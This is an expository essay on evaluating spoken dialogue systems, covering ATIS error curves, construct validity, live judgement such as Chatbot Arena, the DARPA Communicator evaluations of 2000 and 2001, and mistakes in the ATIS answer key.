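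A larger test can still set a fixed task. In 1993 the ATIS organisers enlarged the database from 11 cities to 46 and from 765 flights to 23,457. This allowed harder travel problems, but a system still only had to retrieve flights and related facts from a table. Raji and colleagues make the same point with a Sesame Street storybook about a museum that is said to contain everything in the whole wide world, which adding rooms would not make true.

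### Why gains shrink on a fixed test

Liberman sums up thirty years of common tasks by noting that error rates fall by a fixed percentage each year, towards a floor that depends on the task and the quality of the data. One way to write this is:

E(t) = F + (E₀ − F) × rᵗ

Here E(t) is the error rate after t years, E₀ is the starting error rate and F is the floor. Teams can remove only the excess over the floor, which starts at E₀ − F, and r is the share of that excess that remains from one year to the next. Each year's gain is r times the previous year's.

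Suppose the error starts at 40%, the floor is 8%, and teams remove a quarter of the excess every year, so r is 0.75. In the first year, the excess falls from 32 points to 24, and the error falls from 40% to 32%.

| Year | Error rate | Gain in that year | Gain as a share of the previous year's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0% | – | – |
| 1 | 32.0% | 8.0 points | 20% |
| 2 | 26.0% | 6.0 points | 19% |
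| 5 | 15.6% | 2.5 points | 14% |
| 10 | 9.8% | 0.6 points | 6% |

The teams remain equally effective, removing a quarter of the remaining removable errors each year, yet the yearly gain falls from 8 points to 0.6. Liberman says that a 1% improvement is a reason to celebrate.

The later gains are also hard to detect. By the rough formula that Boisen and Bates used for ATIS, a test of 1,000 queries can't separate two systems with error rates near 14% unless those rates differ by a little over 2 points. In this example, every yearly gain from year 6 onwards is smaller than that. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), a study of 60 language-model benchmarks, defines saturation as the loss of reliable power to separate the leading models. By that definition, a test can saturate well before the error rate reaches its floor, as it does here in year 6, when the error rate is still 13.7%, nearly 6 points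 above the floor.

Early scores can't be used to estimate the floor, because a one-point change in a single year's error makes the forecast useless. The errors for years 0, 1 and 2 in the table (40, 32 and 26) imply a floor of 8%. If the third error had been 27, the same calculation would put the floor at 18.7%. If it had been 25, the floor would be below zero, which is impossible.

Even when error rates really have stopped falling, better methods may still lower them. Liberman gives the example of Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone conversations on which speech recognisers had stalled at word error rates of 20 to 30% around 2000. Error rates fell again as methods improved, and Church and Hestness report that several companies now claim rates within the range at which human transcribers disagree.

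These numbers don't measure ability outside the test. Suppose that after year 10 the evaluators try the same systems on medical appointments, with no further training. If the error rate is 12%, the teams have evidently learned something general, and the flight test just had few errors left that they could remove. If it is 38%, most of what they learned was about flights. The flight curve is the same in both cases. It would also be the same if the systems had become much better at asking questions between years 5 and 10, because the test doesn't count that as an improvement.

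The curve therefore isn't evidence that systems got better at conversation while it was steep or that dialogue research stalled once it flattened, though critics of fixed tasks sometimes treat the flat part as evidence of a stall.

### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. Construct validity is different from reproducibility. The ATIS scoring program would give the same answers the same score every time, including answers that were right only by luck.

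Church and Hestness think their field has made considerable progress on reproducibility by sharing code and data, but much less on validity. They mention the paper that introduced BLEU as one exception, because it checked the metric's scores against human ratings. They also complain that the literature is turning into a giant leaderboard, where a paper's acceptance depends almost entirely on its numbers.

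How well a benchmark score supports a claim depends on the claim as much as on the test. A good ATIS score is strong evidence that a system can answer recorded queries about flights. It is weaker evidence that the system could help someone book a trip, and even weaker evidence that it understands spoken English.

Raji and colleagues object mainly to claims that a benchmark measures general ability. One of their two main examples is GLUE, a set of tests that its makers presented as a general evaluation of language understanding. The makers collected about 30 proposals in an informal survey of colleagues, then filtered them largely on practical grounds, such as licensing and whether systems still had room to improve. They did not derive the tests from a theory of what understanding consists of. Raji and colleagues argue that the common task method suited narrow, practical jobs such as speech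 recognition, but that once researchers stretched it to cover general ability, it began to promote the "glamour and deceit" it had been set up to prevent.

This criticism only partly applies to booking tests. Raji and colleagues recommend benchmarks for concrete, well-scoped tasks, and booking a flight is one. Their argument supports using a booking score to compare booking systems but counts against using it to rank systems by how well they converse.

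Bean and colleagues show that researchers often do not examine whether a benchmark's results support their claims. Their 29 expert reviewers read 445 papers from leading conferences, each of which introduced or substantially changed a benchmark.

| What the paper did | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability it set out to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measured that ability | 53.4% |
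| Compared the results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The percentages are approximate, because two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). A benchmark without a justification may still be valid, but readers have to take the claim on trust, which shared tests were supposed to make unnecessary.

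Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested validity directly in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* by running 53 language models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks that measure the same ability should rank the models in much the same order, and should agree less with benchmarks that measure other abilities. Capability benchmarks often failed this test. Rankings on reasoning benchmarks, for instance, agreed about as well with rankings on knowledge benchmarks as with one another.

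In a comparison of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, scores tended to be more alike between two benchmarks with the same scoring format, such as multiple choice, than between two on the same subject. Scores apparently measure skill with the format to some extent.

Critics can take these results as proof that the labels on benchmarks mean little. Defenders can reply that if strong models are strong at nearly everything, one easily run test predicts the rest. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that a single general ability may explain many of the scores. But to save computing time, they left out every benchmark with more than one turn of conversation, so their results don't show whether either interpretation applies to dialogue systems. A shared ranking also doesn't show how well the models perform. The best of 53 models on a flight test could also be the best on medical appointments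 and still get half the appointments wrong.

### What defenders of the shared task reply

Defenders of a fixed task answer the closed-problem argument partly by pointing to the cost of changing tasks. Hirschman estimated that each ATIS evaluation took more than five person-years of work, or at least $500,000. A new task every year would require new data, rules and annotation, and teams would have to rebuild their systems. In 1993, moving a system from air travel to a task as similar as managing a schedule still took several person-months, on top of many hours of data collection.

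Their argument from repeatability is stronger. If the task changes every year, a higher error rate could mean that the systems got worse or that the task got harder, and nobody can tell which. A sponsor who wants to know whether ten years of funding achieved anything needs the same test at the start and the end. Comparing teams fairly also requires giving them the same input, which recorded queries make possible. Otherwise, a team could do better because its volunteers happened to speak clearly.

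A wider set of tasks might meet the objection while keeping these advantages. Church and Hestness describe SPEC, a suite of programs used since 1988 to compare computers. Its designers chose a broad range of applications, and manufacturers report the geometric mean of their machine's speed-ups over a reference computer. Suppose a machine runs one of three programs eight times as fast as the reference and the other two no faster. Its average speed-up is 3.3, but its geometric mean is 2, the same as for a machine that runs all three twice as fast. The suite reduces the incentive to specialise but doesn't remove it.

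A benchmark suite for dialogue systems would cost more to build than one for computers, because every task needs its own database and answer key. It also wouldn't satisfy the critics who want users with goals of their own, because evaluators would still choose what the customer wants.

### The case for users with goals of their own

The case for real users starts with Price, who conceded when she introduced ATIS in 1990 that some forms of evaluation might have to wait for the finished system, and that the measure might then be "time to complete a task, or units sold." She also thought that the needs of common evaluation sometimes conflicted with those of well-designed systems.

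Hirschman explained part of the reason four years later. In an interactive system, what the user says determines what the system does next, so evaluation has to include the user rather than rely on recorded input. If one system asks for the date and another asks for the airline, the two conversations diverge and no single recording fits both.

Supporters of live judgement go further and want users who have goals of their own instead of a script. In the invented Denver call, the caller didn't notice that the return was two days early. A traveller with a meeting on one of those days would have had more reason to listen for the date. Real travellers also change their minds. Someone who hears that the flight a day later costs half as much may take it, and a good system would help them do so, but an annotator with a fixed scenario might mark that booking as a failure.

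Some evidence from ATIS supports this worry. In the October 1992 trial, some volunteers failed to find the answer and others ignored the instructions about what to report, which made it hard to calculate how many tasks they had completed. Hirschman and colleagues also warned that a long session is hard to interpret, because the volunteer may have kept repeating a question in frustration or may have been intrigued and wanted to see what the system could do. A person who needs a ticket is less likely to prolong the call out of curiosity.

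A company that has deployed a booking system can see whether customers finish their bookings, ask for a human agent, complain or come back. These measures are the closest to Price's "units sold", and they don't require customers to fill in a form. When companies announced speech recognition error rates close to those of human transcribers, Church and Hestness likewise preferred a blog post's conclusion that the real test is to use the system.

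**Open-conversation prizes.** In the Loebner Prize, first held in 1991, judges exchanged typed messages with programs and people they couldn't see, and tried to tell which was which. The judges' goal was to expose the programs, which is seldom why people talk to a computer. Amazon's Alexa Prize, launched in 2016, came closer to ordinary use. University teams built programs for casual conversation, and Amazon's customers talked with them about whatever they liked, then rated them from 1 to 5. The teams aimed for a coherent and engaging 20-minute conversation. Flight booking gives systems little practice at sustaining one, since a good booking call is short.

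*Chatbot Arena* (2024) introduced a public website for comparing language models. The paper classifies benchmarks by whether their questions are fixed or come from live users, and by whether scoring relies on known answers or on people's preferences. Most benchmarks combine fixed questions with known answers, whereas the Arena was designed to combine live users' questions with their preferences. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a visitor writes any prompt, reads replies from two unnamed models and can continue the conversation. The visitor then votes for one model, for a tie or for "both are bad" before seeing the models' names.

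In the Arena, unlike in ordinary user ratings, visitors can't be swayed by a model's reputation or choose which models they get, so a developer can't send its admirers to its own product. The Arena also can't become a closed problem in quite the way ATIS could, because the prompts keep changing. But developers can still learn what voters like, and a model may win votes with a confident tone or a tidy layout.

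Each method also lacks something a fixed task provides. In the Denver call, a vote taken as soon as the call ended would have favoured the system that booked the wrong return, because the conversation was quick and pleasant. Only an answer key would have exposed the error at that point. Engineers running a deployed service would have learned of it when the traveller complained, perhaps weeks later, and would then have had to work out which part of the system was at fault.

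### What defenders of the shared task reply to live judgement

Collecting live judgements takes time and money. Even *Chatbot Arena* acknowledges that fixed tests with known answers are popular partly because they are cheap and reproducible. Showing that people prefer one system 52% of the time rather than 50% takes about 2,400 votes, by the usual formula for a 95% margin of error. If each vote required two three-minute booking calls, a single comparison would take 240 hours of calls. A team that tests a change every hour can't do that for each change. The Arena collects votes cheaply because visitors get free use of the models in return, but a new booking system may have no visitors.

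Repeatability is also a problem. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* concerns rising standards among the people who judge language models. If people expect more each year, a rating of 4 out of 5 doesn't mean the same thing in 2026 as it did in 2024. Side-by-side votes partly avoid this problem because the same voter judges both models on the same day. But the share of "both are bad" votes, which is the Arena's closest measure of whether a model is good enough, could still rise even if neither model had changed.

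Dialogue systems are hardest to compare fairly in deployed services, because sales also depend on price, advertising and whether customers have an alternative. An airline with no competitor on a route could replace its staff with a poor system and still sell every seat. Companies also serve different customers. One company's callers may want simple return trips while another's are trying to rebook after a cancelled flight.

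The October 1992 trial had this problem on a small scale. Each laboratory recruited its own eight volunteers, so differences between systems were mixed up with differences between people. Hirschman and colleagues considered having the same volunteers use every system in one place, which would have meant installing all the systems on a common computer and allowing for the order in which people used them. This design is even harder to use with people who have goals of their own, because someone who has booked a trip on one system no longer needs to book it on the next.

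Supporters of live judgement can point out that random assignment, as in the Arena, makes comparisons fair on average without making every conversation the same, and that a large service has enough customers to reveal small differences. But they can't offer a cheap test that a small laboratory could run every day. Price accepted that users' liking for a system could be encouraging and could even sell it, but she worried that qualitative judgements were less convincing than automatic measures to people who couldn't observe the system themselves.

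### Where the three views disagree on the facts

Some of the disagreement is about priorities. A sponsor with a limited budget comparing eight laboratories has good reason to accept a less realistic test than an airline deciding whether to replace its telephone staff. The rest of the disagreement depends on four questions that evidence can help answer.

1. **What do the last few points of a score consist of?** If a task becomes a closed problem, late gains should come largely from peculiarities of the test, including mistakes in its answer key. Defenders of shared tasks expect them to reflect real improvements, just smaller ones.
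2. **Does skill at one booking task carry over to others?** Price expected much of the work on air travel to be useful elsewhere. The closed-problem argument predicts that a system's advantage will mostly disappear when the subject changes.
3. **Can scripted or simulated callers stand in for people with their own goals?** Defenders don't need the two groups to behave identically, as long as the better system with one group is also the better system with the other. Supporters of live judgement expect the order to change.
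4. **Is finishing the task what users value?** If satisfaction closely follows task completion, a program that checks the booking can replace most questionnaires and votes. If people care as much about speed, effort or being understood, a system can lead on completion and still be the one that customers avoid.

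## What the Communicator evaluations of 2000 and 2001 showed

All four questions are based on the assumption that a higher score from one year to the next means better systems. The Communicator evaluations are a good check on that assumption because NIST tested eight systems in both 2000 and 2001. The organisers reported large gains and concluded that the programme had achieved its goals. But between the two rounds they had changed the callers, most of the tasks and the way callers learned what to ask for.

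### The programme and its challenge problem

DARPA launched the programme in 1999, according to Levin, Narayanan and colleagues (2000) in *The AT&T-DARPA communicator mixed-initiative spoken dialog system*. It wanted people to be able to use a computer by voice when a keyboard would get in the way. Wallis (2023), in *Revisiting the DARPA Communicator Data using Conversation Analysis*, writes that the military purpose was to let people in the field get information and directions while doing their jobs. The travel tasks put a civilian in a similar position, as a driver with a hands-free phone who needs flights, hotels and hire cars.

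All the laboratories built their systems on the same software framework, Galaxy-II, which a team at MIT had designed. It logged each conversation in detail and let developers combine components from different sources. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, entered a ninth system in 2000 mainly to demonstrate this plug-and-play capability.

DARPA described its target in a story, which Walker, Rudnicky and colleagues reproduce in *DARPA Communicator Evaluation*. At 8 p.m. on a Friday, a traveller is driving to Denver airport after a meeting that has led to three more. The first is in San Diego at 8:30 on Monday, the second is at Miramar, also in San Diego, at 7:30 on Tuesday morning, and the third is in Monterey, hundreds of miles up the coast, from 3 to 5 that afternoon. The traveller pulls over and uses a Communicator to reserve flights, hotels and cars, mostly by speech but also with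 a display and pointing. While booking, the traveller discovers a conflict, then dictates an email telling the group about the changed schedule. All this has to take no more than 10 minutes.

Much of this is harder than filling slots. The traveller knows when the meetings are but not which flights to ask for, so somebody has to work out the flights from the meeting times. The conflict appears only once part of the plan exists, and resolving it may mean undoing an earlier booking. Allen's group would probably have placed this problem above ordinary booking on its scale, among the tasks where a system and a user build a plan together.

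### Two ways of collecting calls

In 2000, NIST planned for 72 people to call each of the nine systems once. It varied the order of the calls so that no system always got the most practiced callers. For the first seven calls, a web page gave the caller a fixed trip in a table. One table described a trip from Phoenix to Seoul, leaving on Wednesday, October 11, and returning the following Sunday, with American Airlines as the preferred airline. For the last two calls, callers chose a holiday and a business trip that they might want to take. The reservations were entirely simulated, according to Walker, Aberdeen and Sanders (2002), in *2000 Communicator Evaluation*.

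The organisers were unhappy that callers simply read the table aloud. When a system asked for a date, a caller might answer "Wednesday, October 11th, 2000", which few people would say to a travel agent. The organisers also thought the table discouraged callers from taking the initiative, because it made the task look like filling in a form. Some people also doubted that callers who didn't need the trip were seriously trying to book it.

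The 2001 evaluation was meant to be more realistic. It ran for six months on a free telephone number that callers could use at any time. NIST recruited about 290 frequent travellers, who each made at least six trips a year, and assigned each to one system. One group was to call four times, whenever they had real travel to plan. The other group was to make ten calls: four for fixed scenarios to get used to the system, then four for real trips, then two for more fixed scenarios. Callers earned a bonus for completing an itinerary.

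This time callers heard each fixed scenario as a recording. They could replay it and take notes, but had no written version to read from during the call. The verbs varied between recordings ("fly", "travel", "go", "depart") so that callers would remember the trip and not the wording.

| | 2000 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Nine days, at fixed hours | Six months, at any hour |
| Systems | Nine | Eight |
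| Calls | 662 | 1,242 |
| Simple fixed trips | 225 one-way, 300 round trips | 198 round trips |
| Complex fixed trips | None | 350 |
| Trips the callers chose | 137 | 694 |
| Callers | Native speakers of American English | Frequent travellers, including some non-native speakers |
| Telephones | Landlines | Any, including mobiles and speakerphones |
| Use of systems | Each system once | One system, four or ten times |
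| Fixed scenarios | Written table | Recorded description |
| Bonus for completing an itinerary | No | Yes |

Only about half of the callers recruited in 2001 produced a full set of calls that NIST could analyse (77 in the four-call group and 69 in the ten-call group). Defective logs explain some of the shortfall, but many callers did not finish their schedule. If they stopped because they disliked their system, the later calls came disproportionately from people who liked theirs.

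### Completion

For 2001, the organisers combined what callers said they needed with what they said they had booked, and gave each call one of three scores. A call scored 0 if the caller booked nothing, 1 if the caller booked only the flights, and 2 if the caller also made the car and hotel arrangements. In a companion paper, Walker and colleagues give the results for each system under a random number. (Number 7 is missing because that system took part only in 2000.)

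| System | Flights, car and hotel | Flights only | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.00% | 36.30% | 13.70% |
| 4 | 42.41% | 44.30% | 13.29% |
| 3 | 41.43% | 46.43% | 12.14% |
| 8 | 35.71% | 42.86% | 21.43% |
| 9 | 26.39% | 36.81% | 36.81% |
| 1 | 16.96% | 55.56% | 27.46% |
| 5 | 0.00% | 89.02% | 10.98% |
| 6 | 0.00% | 86.55% | 13.45% |
| All calls | 25.53% | 55.92% | 18.56% |

The figure for full completion, 25.53%, looks poor, but it includes two systems that could not have scored above zero. The laboratories behind systems 5 and 6 never built car and hotel booking, because they couldn't get a realistic database. Without those two, the average is

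(16.96 + 50.00 + 41.43 + 42.41 + 35.71 + 26.39) ÷ 6 = 35.5%

This is an unweighted mean, so each system counts equally however many calls it received. Weighting by calls would make little difference, since the published percentages imply about 315 full completions in 899 calls to these six systems, or 35.0%.

Even 35.5% understates what the six systems could do, because many callers didn't want a car or a hotel. Systems 5 and 6 handled many simple trips, but none of their calls scored 2. A caller who wanted only a flight and got it must therefore have scored 1, the same as a caller who also wanted a hotel and failed to get one. All 350 complex calls required a car and hotel, and callers said that 210 of the 694 real trips did too. Full completion was therefore possible in only 560 of the 1,242 calls, or 45%.

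If the six systems received the same mix of trips as the whole group, they fully completed nearly four fifths of the calls that needed a car and hotel. If all 210 real trips that needed both went to these six systems, the share is about two thirds. Either way, they did far better than the 25.53% in the bottom row suggests. Both estimates depend on callers' own reports, and some callers will have missed mistakes, as the invented Denver caller did.

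The ranking of the systems also depends on the measure. Walker and colleagues put systems 2, 3, 4 and 8 in the top group for completion, with 1, 5, 6 and 9 below them. But a traveller who wanted only a flight would have had the best chance with system 5, because only 11% of its callers ended up with nothing.

### Time and word errors

Simple trips took about as long in 2001 as in 2000. Complex trips took longer, but their average stayed below the 10 minutes in DARPA's story. Across all the 2001 calls the average was probably seven or eight minutes. (Sanders and Le of NIST don't give it directly, but they describe a difference of 87 seconds between successful and unsuccessful calls as about 20%, and one of 9.6 seconds as about 2%.)

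Speech recognition improved. The mean word error rate per call fell from 26.39% to 22.54%, according to Sanders and Le. The median fell further, from 24.0% to 17.3%, because a minority of calls with very high error rates kept the mean high. The standard deviation across all calls rose slightly, from 19.1 to 21.3 points.

The fall in the mean error rate is 3.7 standard errors, which would normally leave little doubt that it was real. But this treats the calls as independent, and some people called ten times. If each person's calls all had the same error rate, the sample size would be the number of callers, 81 in 2000 and about 200 in 2001. The fall would then be about 1.5 standard errors, too small to rule out chance. The real figure lies between these two extremes. Most of the individual systems also improved despite harder material, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Sanders,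 Le and Garofolo, in *Effects of Word Error Rate in the DARPA Communicator Data During 2000 and 2001*, point out that the 2001 callers included non-native speakers and people on mobile phones.

Sanders and colleagues tested whether success depended almost entirely on speech recognition, as some people in the programme had expected. They took a large set of calls from each 2001 system, chosen so that every set had a mean word error rate of about 21%. Completion rates still differed between the systems, and the researchers put much of the difference down to how well each system handled the dialogue.

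NIST also compared the two years at similar word error rates by sorting calls into bands five points wide. Annotators judged more calls complete in 2001 than in 2000, and the difference was significant at the 90% level in five of the twelve bands that had enough calls in both years. Each extra 10 points of word error went with a drop in completion of 9.1 points in 2000, but only 6.7 points in 2001. Sanders and Le credit the laboratories with better strategies for finishing the task in spite of errors, which they call an important accomplishment.

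### The organisers' conclusion

Walker and colleagues compared the 2000 and 2001 results on completion, recognition and duration, which analysis with a statistical model called PARADISE had shown to be important to callers' satisfaction. Completion rose for domestic round trips, international round trips and callers' own trips. Recognition improved, calls about simple trips took no longer, and calls about complex trips averaged less than 10 minutes. Walker and colleagues conclude that the programme's goal of "conversational interaction for complex tasks has been achieved."

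In the companion paper, almost the same people wrote more modestly that the programme had achieved its goal of demonstrating "a baseline functionality" for such interaction. This wording suggests only a starting point, while the first suggests a finished job.

The people who drew these conclusions were not neutral. They included researchers from all eight laboratories whose systems were tested, along with NIST and MITRE, and DARPA paid for the work. But they published the unflattering figures by system and enough about the design for others to check their reasoning.

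### What the calls left out of the challenge

The telephone calls covered only part of the challenge problem, with no display or pointing, no dictated email and no planned conflict. In *2001 Communicator Evaluation*, Walker, Aberdeen and Sanders (2003) acknowledge that the original vision was of interfaces that would combine speech with graphics, maps and gestures, but that "the actual research" used speech alone.

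The tasks that remained were also easier than in the original vision. One of the hardest scenarios in 2001 asked for flights from Boston to Detroit, on to San Francisco and back to Boston, all on Northwest Airlines, with a compact car and a single room in a downtown hotel in Detroit. The evaluators had planned the trip in advance and left the caller with a long list of slot values. The recording gave the date and approximate time of each flight, so the caller didn't have to work them out from a list of meetings. The scenario also needed a car and hotel in only one city, whereas the original vision had them in both cities away from home.

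An average below 10 minutes is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds. DARPA's limit covered the conflict and the email as well as the bookings. The average for complex trips also included systems 5 and 6, which spent no time on cars and hotels and whose complex calls took about as long as their simple ones. An average can also be under 10 minutes even if many calls ran longer or many callers gave up early.

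Nobody attempted the whole challenge in these calls, so the results don't justify counting it as met. There was still good reason to test speech alone. A research programme has to test its technology in parts, a fault in the display or the email software would have made the dialogue scores harder to interpret, and the laboratories had plenty to do on speech.

The completion score also doesn't show whether the calls were good conversations. Wallis, whose paper first appeared in 2008, searched the transcripts for signs of frustration. Only three calls contained unmistakable swearing, so he looked for the phrase "start over" and found it in 239 of the 1,684 calls in the published data, including one call that contained it 13 times. This isn't a failure rate, since at least one system told callers at the start that they could use the phrase, and some callers used it early on because starting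 again was quicker than correcting a recognition error.

Wallis then studied two calls closely. In one, a woman asked to fly from Duluth, Minnesota, to Chicago. The system recognized "Duluth" as "Toulouse" and read back "Toulouse Minnesota", which she accepted, apparently hearing the name she had said. When it found no flights, it asked whether she wanted to leave on a different date. She indignantly said no, and it asked whether she wanted to start over. She did, and it made the same mistake again. Wallis suggests she would have spotted the problem at once if the system had mentioned that flights to Toulouse go through London or Paris.

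In the other call, a man wanted to fly from Atlanta to London. The system offered him an evening flight on United. He said he preferred British Airways, and the system told him there were no such flights. He tried several other ways of asking, apparently because he didn't believe it. He then gave up and asked for "the original", meaning the United flight, but the system offered him the third flight on a list of 14. When he said "go back", it repeated the third flight.

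Both systems could accept a date or an airline before asking for it, which companies selling telephone systems called mixed initiative, but neither could follow a caller who paused the booking to find out why there were no flights. Wallis argues that this second kind of initiative lets people repair a conversation. He chose these calls because they went wrong, so they show that the problem existed but not how often it occurred. Still, a traveller who discovers a conflict halfway through a booking has to pause and ask about it, and the challenge problem depended on this.

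### Whether 2001 can be compared with 2000

Sanders and Le write that most of the 2001 tasks "are not directly comparable" to those of 2000. They decided against pooling the two sets of calls, although a larger sample would have made it easier to detect small effects.

Several of the changes probably made the 2001 results look better. In 2000, callers never used the same system twice, so they couldn't learn how it behaved, but in 2001 most calls came from people who had used their system before. Half the laboratories also set up web pages for their callers, often with instructions, commands for making corrections or a sample conversation. Frequent travellers are likely to know how airlines name their fares and airports. A bonus for completing an itinerary gives callers a reason to persist with a bad system, or to accept a flight that isn't quite the one they wanted.

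Other changes made the test harder. Mobile phones, speakerphones and non-native accents make speech more difficult to recognise. In 2001, more systems let callers interrupt, which also complicates recognition. A recorded scenario is easier to misremember than a table on a screen. Because some changes made the test easier and others made it harder, nobody can tell from the totals whether they cancel out.

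The measurement of completion changed too. Annotators at AT&T judged the 2000 calls, but in 2001 the laboratories that had built the systems did part of the annotation, together with NIST. Until about July 1, 2001, the questionnaire's instructions also didn't make clear whether callers who had booked a flight but no hotel should say they had completed the task. NIST replaced the early answers with the annotators' verdicts, which reversed the result for only 48 calls, fewer than 4%.

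Missing data could matter more, because faulty logs, missing questionnaires and similar problems removed over 12% of the 2001 calls from NIST's analysis, compared with 1.3% in 2000. If calls that went badly were more likely to leave a faulty log, the 2001 completion rate is too high. NIST also dropped calls too short for anyone to have booked a trip, many of which had ended in a crash. Sanders and colleagues counted 32 of these in 2000, or 5% of calls, and 23 in 2001, or 1.7%. The later systems seem to have crashed less, but dropping these calls hides that improvement by raising the 2000 completion rate more than the 2001 rate.

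### The evidence that the systems did improve

The round trips allow the fairest comparison between the two years. Two of the six fixed scenarios in 2001, one domestic and one international, closely resembled trips from 2000, and completion rose on both. Practice can explain little of the rise. These were the first two scenarios on the list, and callers did the first four before anything else, so most would have been on their first or second call to the system. However, the callers, the bonus and the recorded instructions still differed between the years.

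Because NIST compared calls with equal word error rates, better recognition can't explain the gain either. Sanders and Le attribute the gain to the systems, but part of it may come from the callers. Someone on a fifth call, or someone who has read a page of correction commands, will recover from errors more easily even if the system hasn't changed.

The evaluation could have measured how much practice helped, because people in the ten-call group made four scenario calls before planning their real trips, while those in the four-call group began with real trips. Sanders and Le mention comparing the two groups for this purpose, but their paper gives no result.

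A rough calculation indicates how much there is to explain. In 2000, callers reported completing the task in 62.0% of calls on average across the nine systems, according to Stallard. In 2001 they reported booking at least the flights in 81.4% of calls, a rise of 19.4 points. On NIST's estimate for 2000, each point of word error cost 0.84 points of reported completion. The mean word error rate fell by 3.85 points, so better recognition would account for

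3.85 × 0.84 = 3.2 points

That leaves about 16 points unexplained. Part of this rise comes from dropping the ninth system. If nobody had completed a trip on it, the other eight would have averaged just under 70% in 2000, and the unexplained rise would shrink to between 8 and 9 points. Another part comes from the definition of completion, because the 2001 figure counts callers who got a flight but not the hotel they needed. The rest comes from both better dialogue handling and easier conditions, but the totals don't show how much each contributed.

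Some of the improvement probably came from adding missing city names, which would have helped travellers from small towns but was not the advance in conversation that the organisers claimed. Missing city names caused nine of the BBN system's failures in 2000, and Stallard called them "generally trivial to fix". If adding the names had rescued all nine calls, completion of the required scenario would have risen by 11.5 points without any change in how the system conducted a conversation. Across all the systems, scenarios with small or remote airports had the lowest scores in 2000, so other laboratories may have had easy gains to make too.

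The systems probably improved between the two rounds, in recognition and in coping with errors, but the evidence doesn't show by how much. To measure the improvement, NIST would have needed to keep the 2000 versions running and assign some of the 2001 callers to them. Comparisons between systems in the same year are more reliable, because NIST assigned the 2001 callers to systems more or less at random and all the systems were tested on the same kinds of trip.

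The history supports the defenders' argument from repeatability. The organisers had good reasons for each change, and most changes made the calls more like real use, as critics of scripted tests had asked. But the organisers could also have kept a small part of the old test unchanged, with the same kind of callers and the same written tables, and run it alongside the new one.

### What became of the programme and its data

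DARPA had military uses in mind throughout the programme. It tried the technology in small-unit logistics exercises with the Marines, and for 2002 it planned experiments with the Navy on monitoring ships' systems and sensors. The programme has since ended, but its software framework continued as an open-source project called Galaxy Communicator.

The Linguistic Data Consortium released about 62 hours of audio from the 2000 evaluation and about 102 hours from 2001. The 2001 set was free to members and cost others $900, according to the consortium's *New LDC Releases* (2003). Carnegie Mellon University also recorded callers to its own system outside the official tests, and published some of the recordings for research. Bennett and Rudnicky (2002) count 180,605 utterances over three years, nearly 91 hours of speech.

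Other researchers could then use the calls for purposes the organisers hadn't planned. Prasad and Walker (2004), in *2000 Communicator Dialogue Act Tagged*, re-released the 2000 conversations with each utterance labelled by its function, such as asking a question or confirming a date. Henderson, Lemon and Georgila (2005), in *Hybrid Reinforcement/Supervised Learning for Dialogue Policies from COMMUNICATOR data*, used the calls to train a program to choose what a system should do next. They had to allow for the fact that any fixed set of recordings covers only a small part of the situations a system might meet. If no system in the data explained why it had found no flights, researchers can't tell from the recordings whether an explanation would have helped the caller.

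The evaluations did not become a regular series. Two years of results are too few to estimate how fast errors were falling or where they would level off, since even the simple curve for a fixed test needs at least three years of results. Eight years after the 2001 evaluation, *The Spoken Dialog Challenge* (Black and Eskenazi, 2009) proposed a new shared evaluation. It reported that people had discussed the idea for some time and described its proposal as the first attempt to act on those discussions.

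## What the last few points of a benchmark score consist of

The Communicator evaluations ended before anyone could see where their scores would level off. Researchers used other booking tests for much longer, and in 2018 they were still setting records on ATIS queries that volunteers had spoken in the early 1990s. One record from around 2018 beat the previous one by little more than a tenth of a point.

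According to the closed-problem argument, the last few points come from quirks of the test, while defenders of shared tasks see real but smaller improvements. Researchers can test this by correcting the answer key, or by scoring all the systems with the same program, and checking which gains remain. They have done so for ATIS, MultiWOZ and τ-bench.

### ATIS as a labelling test

The ATIS scores of the 2010s come from a much narrower test than the one NIST ran. Researchers kept only the text of class A queries, the ones that make sense by themselves, and used 4,978 for training and 893 for testing. The system gives each word one of 127 labels. *Rationally Reappraising ATIS-based Dialogue Systems* (Niu and Penn, 2019) gives the example "American airlines leaving Phoenix". "American" begins an airline name, "airlines" continues it, "leaving" belongs to no slot, and "Phoenix" begins a departure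 city. A program compares the system's slots with the answer key and calculates F1.

In 2013, the first slot-filling system built on a recurrent neural network had a reported F1 of 93.98. Reported F1 then rose to 95.08 in 2014, 95.66 in 2016, 95.79 in 2017 and 97.86 in 2018. The gap to a perfect score shrank by nearly two thirds, from 6.0 points to 2.1. But some of the gains were very small. The 2017 record beat the previous one by 0.13 points, or about four of the test's 2,837 slots.

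In 2010, Gokhan Tur, Dilek Hakkani-Tür and Larry Heck asked what was left to be understood in ATIS. They objected that the systems of the time, which relied on short runs of neighbouring words, tended to fit every query to one they had already seen. Béchet and Raymond (2018), in *Is ATIS Too Shallow to Go Deeper for Benchmarking Spoken Language Understanding*, returned to the question for neural networks and examined the last 5% of errors. By Niu and Penn's account, they traced about half of these errors to the answer key. Some labels were missing or swapped, and some queries had two reasonable readings but the key allowed only one. When a query named the same thing twice, the key sometimes labelled only the first mention, so a system that labelled both lost points.

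Niu and Penn then went through the whole data set and found that 65 of the 2,837 test slots, or 2.29%, had the wrong label, about twice the rate in the training data. Systems at the time were reporting error rates of 1.2% to 6%, so the rate of wrong labels was comparable to many of the error rates researchers were trying to measure.

Most of the mistakes in the answer key gave a city or a time the wrong role. In "All flights before 10 am Boston Denver", for example, the key labelled Denver as the departure city. In "List airports in Arizona, Nevada and California please", it treated Arizona and Nevada as one name. The key also labelled "noon" as a period of the day in four places in the test, but always as a time in the training data, so a system that learned the training labels is marked wrong there. In another 46 test queries, a placeholder replaces a rare word. Five of these consist of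 "What is" and the placeholder, which is too little to determine the right label.

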